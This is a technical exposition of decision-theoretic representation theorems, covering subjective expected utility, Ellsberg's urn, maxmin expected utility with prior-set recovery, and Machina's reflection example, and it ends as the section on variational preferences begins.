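# Which behavioural axioms let us infer a system's objective and beliefs from its choices

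## What it means to infer a utility and a belief from choices

Decision theory studies how choices relate to desires and beliefs. One of its main tools is the representation theorem, which proves that a system's choices meet a list of conditions (the axioms) exactly when some formula of a particular kind reproduces them. The formula contains a utility function, which scores outcomes, and some form of belief, which weighs the ways the facts might turn out. The system can be a person, a firm or a computer program, since the theorem concerns only its choices.

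In the 1920s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they will bet on it. The statistician Bruno de Finetti independently made much the same proposal. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys the work that followed and describes a difficulty that Ramsey already saw. Willingness to bet depends on what the money is worth to the bettor as well as on the bettor's confidence. Someone who refuses an even-odds bet on rain may doubt that it will rain, or may just hate losing the stake. An observer therefore has to infer the utility and the belief together, from the same choices, and needs a way to separate their effects.

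### States, acts and lotteries

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a convenient way to infer a utility and a belief from choices, and most later work adopted it. They measured unknown chances by comparing them with known ones. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) explains the method with their original example of a horse race and a roulette wheel. Past frequencies give the odds on the wheel, but not the probability that a particular horse will win a particular race.

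A state is one complete way the uncertain facts might turn out, and exactly one state is true. In the race, each state specifies which horse wins. *S* is the set of states, which we can take to be finite, and *X* is the set of outcomes, or prizes. A lottery gives each outcome a known probability, as the wheel does. An act *f* assigns each state *s* a lottery *f*(*s*), which it delivers if *s* is true. The probability of outcome *x* in that lottery is *f*(*s*)(*x*). For example, an act could pay $100 with probability 1/2 if Horse 1 wins and nothing if any other horse wins. A constant act delivers the same lottery in every state.

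We can also mix two acts *f* and *g*. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture α*f* + (1 − α)*g* is the act that gives, in each state *s*, the lottery *f*(*s*) with probability α and *g*(*s*) with probability 1 − α. The observer's data are a preference relation over all these acts. We write *f* ≿ *g* if the system ranks *f* at least as high as *g*, *f* ≻ *g* if it ranks *f* strictly higher, and *f* ∼ *g* if it is indifferent between them.

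Constant acts isolate the utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can't infer from the ranking alone how large the gaps between the cities are. To measure them, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if the scale runs from 0 to 1, or 4 if it runs from 1 to 5, and both scales carry the same information.

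An observer can isolate the same traveller's belief by offering a choice between two bets. The first gives Cardiff if Horse 1 wins and Amsterdam if not. The second uses a wheel that gives Cardiff with chance *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. If the traveller is indifferent at *p* = 0.2, they treat Horse 1 as having a 20 per cent chance of winning. How much they like Cardiff doesn't affect the result, because both bets offer the same two prizes. This is Anscombe and Aumann's definition of subjective probability. The procedure will produce a number for almost anyone, but the numbers behave like probabilities only if the person's choices meet certain consistency conditions.

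### The axioms and the theorem

Five axioms spell out what hanging together requires.

1. *Weak order.* The system can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive. For all *f*, *g* and *h*: either *f* ≿ *g* or *g* ≿ *f*; and if *f* ≿ *g* and *g* ≿ *h*, then *f* ≿ *h*.
2. *Continuity.* No act is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it fails to wash out. If *f* ≻ *g* ≻ *h*, there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that α*f* + (1 − α)*h* ≻ *g* ≻ β*f* + (1 − β)*h*.
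3. *Independence.* Mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone. For all *f*, *g*, *h* and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1: *f* ≿ *g* if and only if α*f* + (1 − α)*h* ≿ α*g* + (1 − α)*h*.
4. *Monotonicity.* An act that does at least as well in every state is at least as good overall. If *f*(*s*) ≿ *g*(*s*) for every *s*, then *f* ≿ *g*. (To compare two lotteries, compare the constant acts that deliver them.)
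5. *Non-degeneracy.* The system cares about something. There are acts *f* and *g* with *f* ≻ *g*.

The theorem, in the form that Peter Fishburn gave it in 1970, states that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a probability distribution *P* on the states and a non-constant utility function *u* on the outcomes such that the system ranks acts by

*V*(*f*) = Σₛ *P*(*s*) · [ Σₓ *f*(*s*)(*x*) · *u*(*x*) ].

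The inner sum is the expected utility of the lottery that *f* delivers in state *s*. The outer sum averages these expected utilities over the states, weighted by *P*, to give the subjective expected utility of *f*. *P* is unique, and *u* is unique up to a positive affine change, meaning that any other utility that represents the same preferences in this way has the form *au* + *b* with *a* > 0, like the two scales for Bangkok.

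On constant acts, the first three axioms are the ones that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for lotteries with known chances, and they give us the utility function *u*. We can then write every act as a list of expected utilities, one per state. By monotonicity, only this list matters, since two acts with the same list are equally good in every state. Independence, applied to acts that vary with the state, implies that the ranking of lists follows a weighted sum with one fixed weight per state. Monotonicity also keeps the weights from being negative, and rescaling them to add up to one gives the probabilities *P*(*s*).

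Without non-degeneracy, we cannot infer a system's belief from its choices. A system that is indifferent between all outcomes is also indifferent between all bets, so every *P* fits its behaviour. Monotonicity compares lotteries without regard to the state in which they arrive, so it assumes that a prize is worth the same whichever state occurs.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory does not use a roulette wheel or any other lottery with known probabilities. Acts map states directly to outcomes, and a system's choice between bets on two events reveals which event it treats as likelier. A further axiom requires that states can be divided into ever finer events, so that events of every probability exist and can replace the lotteries.

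Anscombe and Aumann's shortcut assumes expected utility for known chances, as Laeven and Stadje (2026) point out in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, but people often violate expected utility there too. The classic example is Maurice Allais's, from 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and 1 of nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. The second pair is the first with 66 chances of $2,400 replaced by 66 chances of nothing on both sides, and under independence that change should not affect the preference. For someone who chooses like this, different calibrating lotteries can yield different utility scales, so there is a problem with inferring utility even before beliefs are considered. Maxmin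 expected utility and variational preferences, two later alternatives to subjective expected utility in this setting, keep the assumption about known chances and relax independence only for acts that depend on the state.

### Ellsberg's urn

The reason for relaxing it there is a thought experiment. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a class of situations in which many reasonable people violate Savage's axioms and have no wish to conform to them. The best-known example is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

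| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. Both times they choose the bet with a known chance of winning, which is 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow.

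No probability distribution *P* fits these choices, whatever the utility of money, as long as $100 has a higher utility than $0. The preference for red over black requires *P*(red) > *P*(black). The other preference requires *P*(black) + *P*(yellow) > *P*(red) + *P*(yellow), and subtracting *P*(yellow) from both sides leaves *P*(black) > *P*(red), which contradicts the first inequality. A minority of people have both preferences the other way round. This reverses both inequalities, so no *P* fits their choices either.

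Gilboa and Marinacci show how people's choices between bets on the colour of a ball violate independence. A half-and-half mixture of the bets on red and yellow gives a 1/2 chance of $100 if the ball is red or yellow, and nothing if it is black. Mixing the bet on "red or yellow" half and half with nothing gives the same act. Likewise, half black plus half yellow equals half "black or yellow" plus half nothing. By independence, someone who prefers red to black must therefore prefer the red-yellow mixture to the black-yellow mixture, and so must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but people choose "black or yellow".

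An observer who ignored all this and ran the horse-race calibration would still get definite numbers. Suppose a bettor treats the bet on red as equal to a bet on a wheel with a 1/3 chance of winning, the bets on black and on yellow as equal to 1/4 each, and the bet on black or yellow as equal to 2/3. These answers fit the usual pattern, but the values for black and yellow add up to only 1/2, not 2/3. The shortfall comes from how good the bettor's information is about each colour, which a single probability cannot represent.

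One argument that the pattern is a mistake is that a coin toss removes the problem. If someone tosses a fair coin and bets on black for heads and yellow for tails, their chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains, the same as for red. Gilboa and Marinacci reply, for a similar urn, that this reasoning depends on a symmetry which real problems seldom have. For example, nobody can toss a coin to turn "the climate warms by four degrees within ten years" into an even chance. There is also evidence that people choose this way when they have time to think. Laboratory experiments have confirmed the pattern many times, and Savage chose against his own axiom when Ellsberg tried the bets on him. In any case, the objection is about how people ought to choose, while an observer who wants to infer a belief has to work with the choices people actually make.

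Ellsberg called these choices "deliberate and orderly" and gave a simple decision rule that describes them. The maxmin rule, which ranks each bet by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities, also describes them. Here, a "weak optimizer" is any system that chooses by a stable rule but breaks one or more of the expected-utility axioms. "Weak" refers to the axioms, not to ability or rationality; Gilboa and Marinacci argue that admitting ignorance of a probability can be more rational than inventing one. The rule must be stable because an observer can infer nothing from a system whose choices change from day to day with no pattern, though such a system also breaks the axioms. Which axiom fails also matters. A bettor in Ellsberg's urn can keep a complete and transitive ranking but violate independence, while another system might leave some pairs of acts unranked.

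### Existence, uniqueness and description

A representation is a formula that combines a utility and a belief to reproduce a system's choices. To infer an objective from behaviour, an observer has to answer three questions about the representation, and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The axioms determine whether a representation exists. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) describes the form these theorems share, which is that preferences satisfy certain axioms if and only if suitable beliefs and utilities exist, and that these are then suitably unique. An observer can therefore test for existence by checking the axioms, without searching through utilities and probabilities. One clear violation, such as Ellsberg's pair of choices, rules out every expected-utility representation, but the system may well have a representation of another kind.

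Even when it is easy to show that a utility function exists, it may not be unique. If an observer knows only how a system ranks a finite list of sure outcomes, and the ranking is complete and transitive, then some utility function represents it, and so does every other function that puts the outcomes in the same order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two outcomes have utilities 2 and 4, and another two have utilities 0 and 5. A fifty-fifty gamble over the first two has the higher average utility, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3. The observer therefore cannot tell from the ranking which gamble the system would take.

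Part of a representation is identifiable if the choices determine it, given the model's assumptions, up to stated harmless changes. In the Anscombe–Aumann theorem, *P* is identifiable exactly, and *u* is identifiable up to its zero point and unit. Changing the zero point or unit doesn't affect predictions of one system's choices, but leaving them undetermined prevents us from comparing utilities between systems. Two travellers with identical preferences over every lottery may differ greatly in how much the outcomes matter to them.

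A representation can exist and be unique without describing anything inside the system. One program might compute *V*(*f*) for each act and pick the act with the highest value. Another might take *e* to the power of each state's expected utility, raise the result to the power *P*(*s*), and multiply across states. Its score is *e* to the power *V*(*f*), so it picks the same acts without computing an average. A long enough lookup table would also pick the same acts, and the theorem assigns all three the same *u* and *P*.

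How much this matters depends on what a preference is, which is disputed. On the revealed-preference view, which is popular among economists, preferences are just dispositions to choose, and the representation is a compact summary of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The two views also differ on the first axiom, which requires the system to rank every pair of options. On the revealed-preference view, a system that always has to choose satisfies this axiom automatically, but if preferences are judgements, a forced choice may not reflect any preference.

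For someone trying to learn a system's objective, the difference matters in new situations. If an observer already knows all the system's choices over one set of acts, *u* and *P* add nothing about choices over those acts. They become useful if the same utility, or the same belief, still describes the system's choices when the states and prizes change. The theorem gives no reason to expect that, though something inside the system that works like a utility would.

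### What the observer gets to see

To apply the theorem, an observer must know the system's preference between every pair of acts, and there are infinitely many acts if lotteries can have any odds. The observer must also know how the system itself distinguishes states and outcomes, and be able to tell indifference from a slight preference, which a single choice does not reveal. A finite list of choices will usually narrow *P* to a range rather than a single value, even if the system satisfies every axiom.

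More questions would narrow the range, but some of them involve choices that nobody can offer. The theorem needs constant acts, which deliver the same outcome in every state. If the outcome is a miserable wet stroll, the act must deliver one whether or not it rains. An observer can only ask the system what it would do, and so gets an answer to a hypothetical question instead of a choice.

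## Maxmin expected utility: the axioms and how the prior set is recovered

Most people betting on Ellsberg's urn choose as if they had several priors (probability distributions over the states) in mind and judged each bet by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. To infer this set of priors from choices, an observer has to know which axioms guarantee that it exists and whether the choices determine it. Gilboa and Schmeidler answered both questions in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). On their account, someone who faces an urn of unknown composition has too little information to form one prior, so they consider a set of priors.

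A bettor at Ellsberg's urn might have a set of priors that all give red a probability of 1/3, with black's probability ranging from 1/6 to 1/2 across the set and yellow getting the rest. Winning has utility 1 and losing 0. The bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black 1/6. "Red or yellow" loses only on black, so its worst prior gives black 1/2 and the bet is worth 1/2. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3 under every prior. This bettor therefore chooses red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most people do.

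### Two axioms in place of independence

Gilboa and Schmeidler use six axioms. Four of them (weak order, continuity, monotonicity and non-degeneracy) are also axioms of expected utility, and the other two replace its independence axiom.

- *Certainty independence.* For all acts *f* and *g*, every constant act *h* and every α strictly between 0 and 1: *f* ≿ *g* if and only if α*f* + (1 − α)*h* ≿ α*g* + (1 − α)*h*.
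- *Uncertainty aversion.* If *f* ∼ *g*, then α*f* + (1 − α)*g* ≿ *f* for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

Full independence lets *h* be any act, and Ellsberg's pattern violates it when *h* is the bet on yellow. For our bettor, a half-and-half mixture of the bets on black and yellow is worth 1/3 whatever the proportions of black and yellow balls. The same mixture of red and yellow is worth only 1/4, because the worst prior for it has half the balls black. Mixing with yellow reverses the bettor's preference for red over black because black and yellow hedge each other, since more black balls mean fewer yellow ones.

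A constant act contributes the same utility in every state, so mixing it with *f* provides no hedge. The worst prior for *f* is still the worst prior for the mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler also argue that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preference.

Certainty independence allows a system to like or dislike hedges, but uncertainty aversion rules out disliking them. Our bettor values black and yellow at 1/6 each and their half-and-half mixture at 1/3, so the hedge is a strict improvement. An expected-utility maximizer is indifferent to hedges and also satisfies both axioms. It is the special case of maxmin expected utility with a single prior.

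### The theorem and what it fixes

Theorem 1 states that a preference relation satisfies weak order, certainty independence, continuity, monotonicity and uncertainty aversion if and only if there are a utility function *u* and a non-empty, closed, convex set *C* of priors such that the system ranks acts by

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of Σₛ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)).

Here *u*(*f*(*s*)) is the expected utility of the lottery that *f* delivers in state *s*. The utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation, as in subjective expected utility. The set *C* is unique if and only if the system also satisfies non-degeneracy, which was also required for a single prior to be unique.

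The recovered prior set is unique only among closed, convex sets. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set contains its limits. Adding averages or limits to a set never lowers the minimum expected utility, so choices cannot reveal whether the set already contained them. For one toss of a coin, someone who thinks the chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3 makes the same maxmin choices as someone who allows every value in between. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, shows that two sets produce the same lowest expectations exactly when they have the same closed convex hull, so an observer can identify only this hull, which is the smallest closed, convex set that contains the original.

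### How the proof builds the set

With finitely many states, the proof needs little more than school geometry. The first step is to take *f* and *g* to be constant acts, as *h* already is. Certainty independence is then ordinary independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives us the utility function *u*.

Next, we assign each act a value. By monotonicity, an act is no better than the best lottery it delivers and no worse than the worst. By continuity, some mixture of those two lotteries is as good as the act, and we take the utility of that mixture as the act's value. An act's profile *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) lists the utility of the lottery it delivers in each state. By monotonicity, two acts with the same profile are equally good, so the value depends only on the profile and we can write it as *I*(*a*). A profile with utility *c* in every state has the value *c*. The other axioms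 give *I* four properties.

1. Raising an entry of *a* never lowers *I*(*a*).
2. *I*(λ*a*) = λ*I*(*a*) for every λ ≥ 0.
3. *I*(*a* + *c*) = *I*(*a*) + *c*, where *a* + *c* adds the same number *c* to every entry.
4. *I*(*a* + *b*) ≥ *I*(*a*) + *I*(*b*).

Property 1 is monotonicity. For property 2, choose the zero of utility so that some lottery *z* has utility 0. Let *g* be an act with profile *a*, and let *y* be a constant act that is exactly as good. By certainty independence, mixing both with *z* in the same proportion keeps them equally good. If the weight on *g* and *y* is λ, the first mixture has profile λ*a* and the second has constant utility λ*I*(*a*), so *I*(λ*a*) = λ*I*(*a*). Property 3 follows in the same way from mixing an act with profile 2*a* and its constant equivalent half and half with a lottery of utility 2*c*.

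Property 4 is the one that uses uncertainty aversion, and together with property 2 it makes *I* superlinear. If *I*(*a*) = *I*(*b*), uncertainty aversion makes the half-and-half mixture at least as good as either, so *I*(½*a* + ½*b*) ≥ ½*I*(*a*) + ½*I*(*b*). If *I*(*a*) is larger, we add the difference to every entry of *b*, apply the equal case, and use property 3 to take the difference out again. Doubling both sides gives the inequality in property 4.

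The profiles worth at least as much as a given profile *b* form a convex region, by properties 2 and 4, and *b* lies on its boundary. Because the region is convex, some hyperplane through *b* (a line for two states, a plane for three) has the whole region on one side. The hyperplane's equation assigns a weight to each state. No weight is negative, because raising an entry of *b* never takes us out of the region. We can therefore rescale the weights to add up to one, which gives a prior, *P*.

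It remains to check that this prior prices *b* correctly and underprices nothing. Write *P*·*a* for the expected value of *a* under *P*. Any profile *a* enters the region once we add *I*(*b*) − *I*(*a*) to all its entries, and so

*P*·*a* − *I*(*a*) ≥ *P*·*b* − *I*(*b*) for every *a*.

The right-hand side is zero. It can't be positive, because the left-hand side is zero for the profile that is 0 in every state. If it were negative, the left-hand side would be twice as negative for the profile 2*b*, which would violate the inequality. So *P*·*b* = *I*(*b*), and *P*·*a* ≥ *I*(*a*) for every other profile. Gilboa and Schmeidler separate a slightly different pair of sets, but the idea is the same.

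Each profile contributes a prior in this way, and *C* is the closed convex hull of these priors. Every prior in *C* gives an act an expected utility at least as high as the act's value, and at least one gives exactly that value, so the value is the minimum expected utility over *C*. Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, describe the same set without hyperplanes, as the set of all priors *P* with *P*·*a* ≥ *I*(*a*) for every *a*.

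To show that the prior set is unique, suppose that two different closed convex sets, *C*₁ and *C*₂, both fit the system's choices. One of them, say *C*₁, contains a prior *Q* that the other lacks. A hyperplane separates *Q* from *C*₂, so some profile has a lower expected value under *Q* than under any prior in *C*₂. Shrinking the profile and adding a constant turns it into an act that the observer can build from available lotteries. The act's lowest expected utility is then smaller over *C*₁ than over *C*₂. Given a choice between the act and a lottery whose utility lies between these two values, the system takes the lottery if its set is *C*₁ and the act if its set is *C*₂. So if the axioms hold, a single choice can refute one of any two rival hypotheses about the prior set.

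### Recovering a prior set from bets

Suppose an observer knows only how the bettor at the urn chooses. Black is state 1, red is state 2 and yellow is state 3, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. The observer measures each bet against a wheel and finds that the bettor values the bet on state 1 the same as a 1/6 chance of the prize, and the bet against state 1 the same as a 1/2 chance.

The bet on state 1 is worth 1/6, which is the lowest value of *p*₁. The bet against it is worth 1/2, which is the lowest value of 1 − *p*₁, so the highest value of *p*₁ is 1/2. Hence *p*₁ ranges over [1/6, 1/2]. The two bets' values add up to 2/3, whereas an expected-utility maximizer's would add up to 1, and the shortfall of 1/3 is the width of the interval.

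With *p*₂ fixed at 1/3, *p*₃ must be 2/3 − *p*₁, so the observer has recovered the whole set, which is the line segment from (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) to (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The bettor might distrust the label on the urn, but the observer can check this with two more bets. If *p*₂ is 1/3 in every prior, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet against it 2/3, so there is no shortfall. The segment also implies a value of 1/6 for the bet on yellow, and any other value would show that the bettor isn't following the maxmin rule.

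The same arithmetic explains the bettor in the previous section who valued black and yellow at 1/4 each but "black or yellow" at 2/3. A set of priors in which the probability of black ranges from 1/4 to 5/12 fits those values.

### Where bets are not enough

Bets sufficed here because only one probability was free to vary. Suppose instead that no information is given about state 2, and that the observer finds the same values for all three states: 1/6 for a bet on any one of them and 1/2 for a bet against it. These are all the nontrivial bets on three states. The largest set of priors that fits these values contains every prior with all three probabilities between 1/6 and 1/2. This set is a hexagon whose corners are the six orderings of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

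A smaller set fits equally well, namely the triangle with corners (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). It uses every other corner of the hexagon, and each probability still ranges from 1/6 to 1/2. The observer needs an act with three different utilities to distinguish the two sets.

| Act | Value over the hexagon | Value over the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on any one state | 1/6 | 1/6 |
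| Bet against any one state | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Utility 0 in state 1, 1/2 in state 2, 1 in state 3 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The expected utility of the last act is *p*₂/2 + *p*₃. Its minimum over the hexagon is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, at (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The triangle doesn't contain that corner, and the minimum over the triangle is 5/12, at both (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). Given a choice between the act and a 3/8 chance of the prize, a system whose prior set is the hexagon would choose the lottery, while one whose prior set is the triangle would choose the act.

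Gilboa and Schmeidler mention that it is easy to construct different sets of priors that give every event the same lowest and highest probability. Halpern gives a more natural example. One bag holds 100 marbles, of which at most 50 are blue and at most 50 are yellow. A second bag has equal numbers of blue and yellow marbles, and nothing else is known about it. Every colour and combination of colours has the same lowest and highest probability in both bags. But a gamble that gains one unit of utility on blue and loses one on yellow has an expected value of exactly 0 in the second bag, while in the first it could be as low as −1/2. Bets on single events can't distinguish the two bags because they don't show how the probabilities of blue and yellow are related.

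Richer acts supply the missing information, and sometimes a few are enough. In the example with the triangle, the observer could also offer the act's two rotations, with utilities (1, 0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1, 0). If all three acts are worth 5/12, the whole set lies within the triangle, because each act's value rules out the priors beyond one edge. Within the triangle, *p*₁ falls to 1/6 only at one corner, *p*₂ only at another, and *p*₃ only at the third. The three bets worth 1/6 therefore show that all three corners belong to the set, so these six exact values determine it completely.

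The observer generally needs the values of many acts, but needn't treat each value as a separate unknown. By properties 2 and 3, an act is worth at least *c* exactly when the same act with *c* subtracted from every entry is worth at least 0. The acts that the system accepts in preference to a sure utility of 0 therefore determine the prior set. Ruscitti, Dubey and Laguzzi (2023), in *Decision-making under risk*, use this fact to identify the set in a model of investors. If the observer has values for only finitely many acts, Quaeghebeur (2012), in *Characterizing the Set of Coherent Lower Previsions*, shows that a finite number of constraints is enough to test whether any prior set could have produced them.

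### A version without lotteries

All of this requires roulette wheels and assumes that the system obeys expected utility when it bets on them. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, proved a version in which acts assign plain prizes to states, as in Savage's theory. The prizes are numbers in an interval, such as amounts of money, and the system prefers more to less.

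The difficulty is to say what a mixture is when there are no lotteries to mix with. Their solution is a ruler made from trade-offs, which measurement theorists call a standard sequence. Choose an event *A* and two prizes *a* and *b*, with *a* better than *b*. Start with a prize *a*₁ that is at least as good as *a*. Then find the prize *a*₂ for which the system is indifferent between

- *a* if *A* happens and *a*₁ if it doesn't, and
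- *b* if *A* happens and *a*₂ if it doesn't.

The improvement from *a*₁ to *a*₂ exactly makes up for getting *b* instead of *a*. Repeating the step from *a*₂ gives *a*₃, and so on. If the system gives *A* the weight ρ when the worse prize falls on it, each step raises utility by the same amount, ρ/(1 − ρ) · [*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)]. By counting steps, the observer can find, for example, a prize whose utility is a third of the way between those of two others, and can restate certainty independence and uncertainty aversion using these counts.

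Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues use seven axioms to derive the same maxmin formula, with a utility that is unique up to a positive affine change and a unique closed convex set of priors. The number of states can be finite, whereas Savage's theory needs infinitely many, but the prizes must form a continuum. Bets that put the worse prize on *A* must still follow expected utility.

The ruler works only if the highest probability of *A* in the prior set is strictly between 0 and 1. If a system is so cautious that its set contains every possible prior, it values each act at the worst prize the act can deliver, so all its choices would be the same if we replaced *u* by any other increasing function. Without lotteries, an observer could learn how that system ranks outcomes but not the relative sizes of the utility gaps between them. With lotteries, the observer can measure the gaps as usual.

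### Objections to the axioms

Weak order requires an agent to rank every pair of acts, though an agent with several priors could leave some pairs unranked. Halpern lists a rule on which one act is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior. Weak order excludes this rule because it leaves many pairs unranked. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the axiom common and don't defend it further. A later section covers systems with incomplete rankings.

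A system violates continuity if it refuses any chance, however small, of some forbidden outcome. An observer who has seen finitely many choices can't distinguish an absolute refusal from a very large finite loss of utility, so this axiom matters little in practice. Monotonicity is a bigger assumption because it makes the value of a prize the same in every state. A later section discusses this problem. Non-degeneracy excludes only systems that are indifferent among all options.

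Certainty independence requires the bettor who values black at 1/6 to value a half chance of that bet, with nothing otherwise, at 1/12, and a half chance of the bet with a half chance of the prize itself at 7/12. The same prior set must therefore apply whether winning is unlikely or nearly certain. *A Test of (Weak) Certainty Independence* (König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann, 2023) reports experimental results that conflict with both this axiom and the weaker form that variational preferences use. The paper calls for models in which the attitude to ambiguity depends on the chance of winning. If attitudes do vary in this way, a prior set recovered from long shots might predict choices between near-certainties badly.

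Uncertainty aversion doesn't describe everyone. A minority at Ellsberg's urn prefer the ambiguous bets, and for them the natural rule takes the highest expected utility over the set instead of the lowest. Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci proposed a rival definition of uncertainty aversion that compares acts only when at least one is unambiguous, and some preferences satisfy it but violate the axiom here. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues accept that their axiom is stronger and defend it. They argue that someone who worries that the true weights will turn out badly for an act should welcome a combination of two acts, because weights that are bad for one may not be as bad for the other. They also admit they know of no tractable formula for the preferences allowed when the axiom is dropped.

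The defence applies only if the randomization happens after the state is settled, as it does in the formal definition of a mixture. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, imagine someone who knows neither Athens nor Beijing and can bet on whether it is at least 20°C in each city. Tossing a coin before the weather is settled to decide which bet they get does not hedge their uncertainty, because they hold one ambiguous bet either way, and the weather in two unfamiliar places now matters to them instead of one. An observer who implements mixtures by tossing a coin first would therefore be testing a different axiom.

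### Machina's reflection example

The hardest cases for the maxmin rule are two examples in Machina's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms* (2009). Machina used them to challenge Choquet expected utility, an earlier rule of Schmeidler's that gives each event a weight but doesn't require the weights to add up like probabilities. Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido showed in *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* (2011) that the examples also count against maxmin expected utility, variational preferences and two other leading models.

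In the reflection example, a box holds 100 balls. Fifty are red or blue in an unknown proportion, and the other fifty are green or purple in an unknown proportion. Akita and Nakamura's version has the following payoffs.

| Act | Red | Blue | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| *f*₂ | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| *f*₃ | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| *f*₄ | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

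Someone who dislikes ambiguity might well prefer *f*₂ to *f*₁, because *f*₁ depends on both unknown splits, while *f*₂ doesn't depend on the split between red and blue. For the same reason, they might prefer *f*₃ to *f*₄. In *Betting on Machina's reflection example*, L'Haridon and Placido (2010) found that over 70 per cent of experimental subjects violated the separability property of Choquet expected utility that the example tests.

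No prior set produces both preferences if each of its priors gives the two groups of balls probability 1/2. Let 0 have utility 0, 200 have utility 1 and 100 have some utility *x* in between, and let *b* and *g* be the probabilities of blue and green. The four expected utilities are

- *f*₁: *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)*b* + *xg*
- *f*₂: *x*/2 + *g*
- *f*₃: *x*/2 + *b*
- *f*₄: *x*/2 + *xb* + (1 − *x*)*g*.

The lowest values of *b* and *g* in the set are *b*₀ and *g*₀. The maxmin value of *f*₂ is *x*/2 + *g*₀, and the value of *f*₁ is at least *x*/2 + (1 − *x*)*b*₀ + *xg*₀. Preferring *f*₂ to *f*₁ therefore requires *g*₀ > *b*₀. By the same calculation, preferring *f*₃ to *f*₄ requires *b*₀ > *g*₀.

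The calculation also shows that, under each prior, the expected utility of *f*₁ is a weighted average of those of *f*₂ and *f*₃, so *f*₁ is a possible hedge between them under the maxmin rule. The people in the example instead see *f*₁ as an act with more unknowns, and this difference produces the conflict. The conflict depends on strict preferences. If the prior set is symmetric between blue and green and lets their probabilities vary independently, the maxmin rule ranks all four acts equally, so a person's indifference between them is no evidence against it.

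*Ambiguity Aversion With Three Outcomes Comment* defends the standard models against a later three-outcome example of Machina's by suggesting that a strict preference there might show only that people don't treat a lottery and its sure equivalent as interchangeable prizes. The reflection example involves no such substitution, so it needs a different answer. *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples* (Dillenberger and Segal, 2015) shows that a model with two stages of uncertainty and without expected utility can accommodate all of Machina's cases.

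Akita and Nakamura keep the maxmin formula but let the system choose its prior set, with a larger penalty for smaller sets. For *f*₂, the system needs to narrow down only the split between green and purple, while for *f*₁ it must narrow down both splits. If the penalty for narrowing is small enough, the system prefers *f*₂ to *f*₁ and *f*₃ to *f*₄. An observer can essentially identify the penalties, but only from choices between lotteries that the system resolves before the state is known. Akita and Nakamura show that without such choices, a system of this kind can be indistinguishable from one that maximizes expected utility with a single prior.

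## Variational preferences: weaker axioms and a cost on each prior

Under the maxmin rule, a prior is either in the set or out of it. Someone betting on an urn may have more graded doubts, with an even split of the colours as their best guess, a 40–60 split quite possible, and a 5–95 split far-fetched but not ruled out. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, attach a cost to each prior. The higher a prior's cost, the less it influences the system's choices. They weakened only one of the maxmin axioms, certainty independence, to get this larger class of variational preferences.

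### Changing the stakes and adding a sure gain

Mixing an act with a constant act shrinks the stakes, because the system now receives the original act only with probability α. It also adds the same amount of utility in every state. Certainty independence requires that neither change affect how the system ranks two acts. The weaker axiom requires only that the added utility not affect the ranking.

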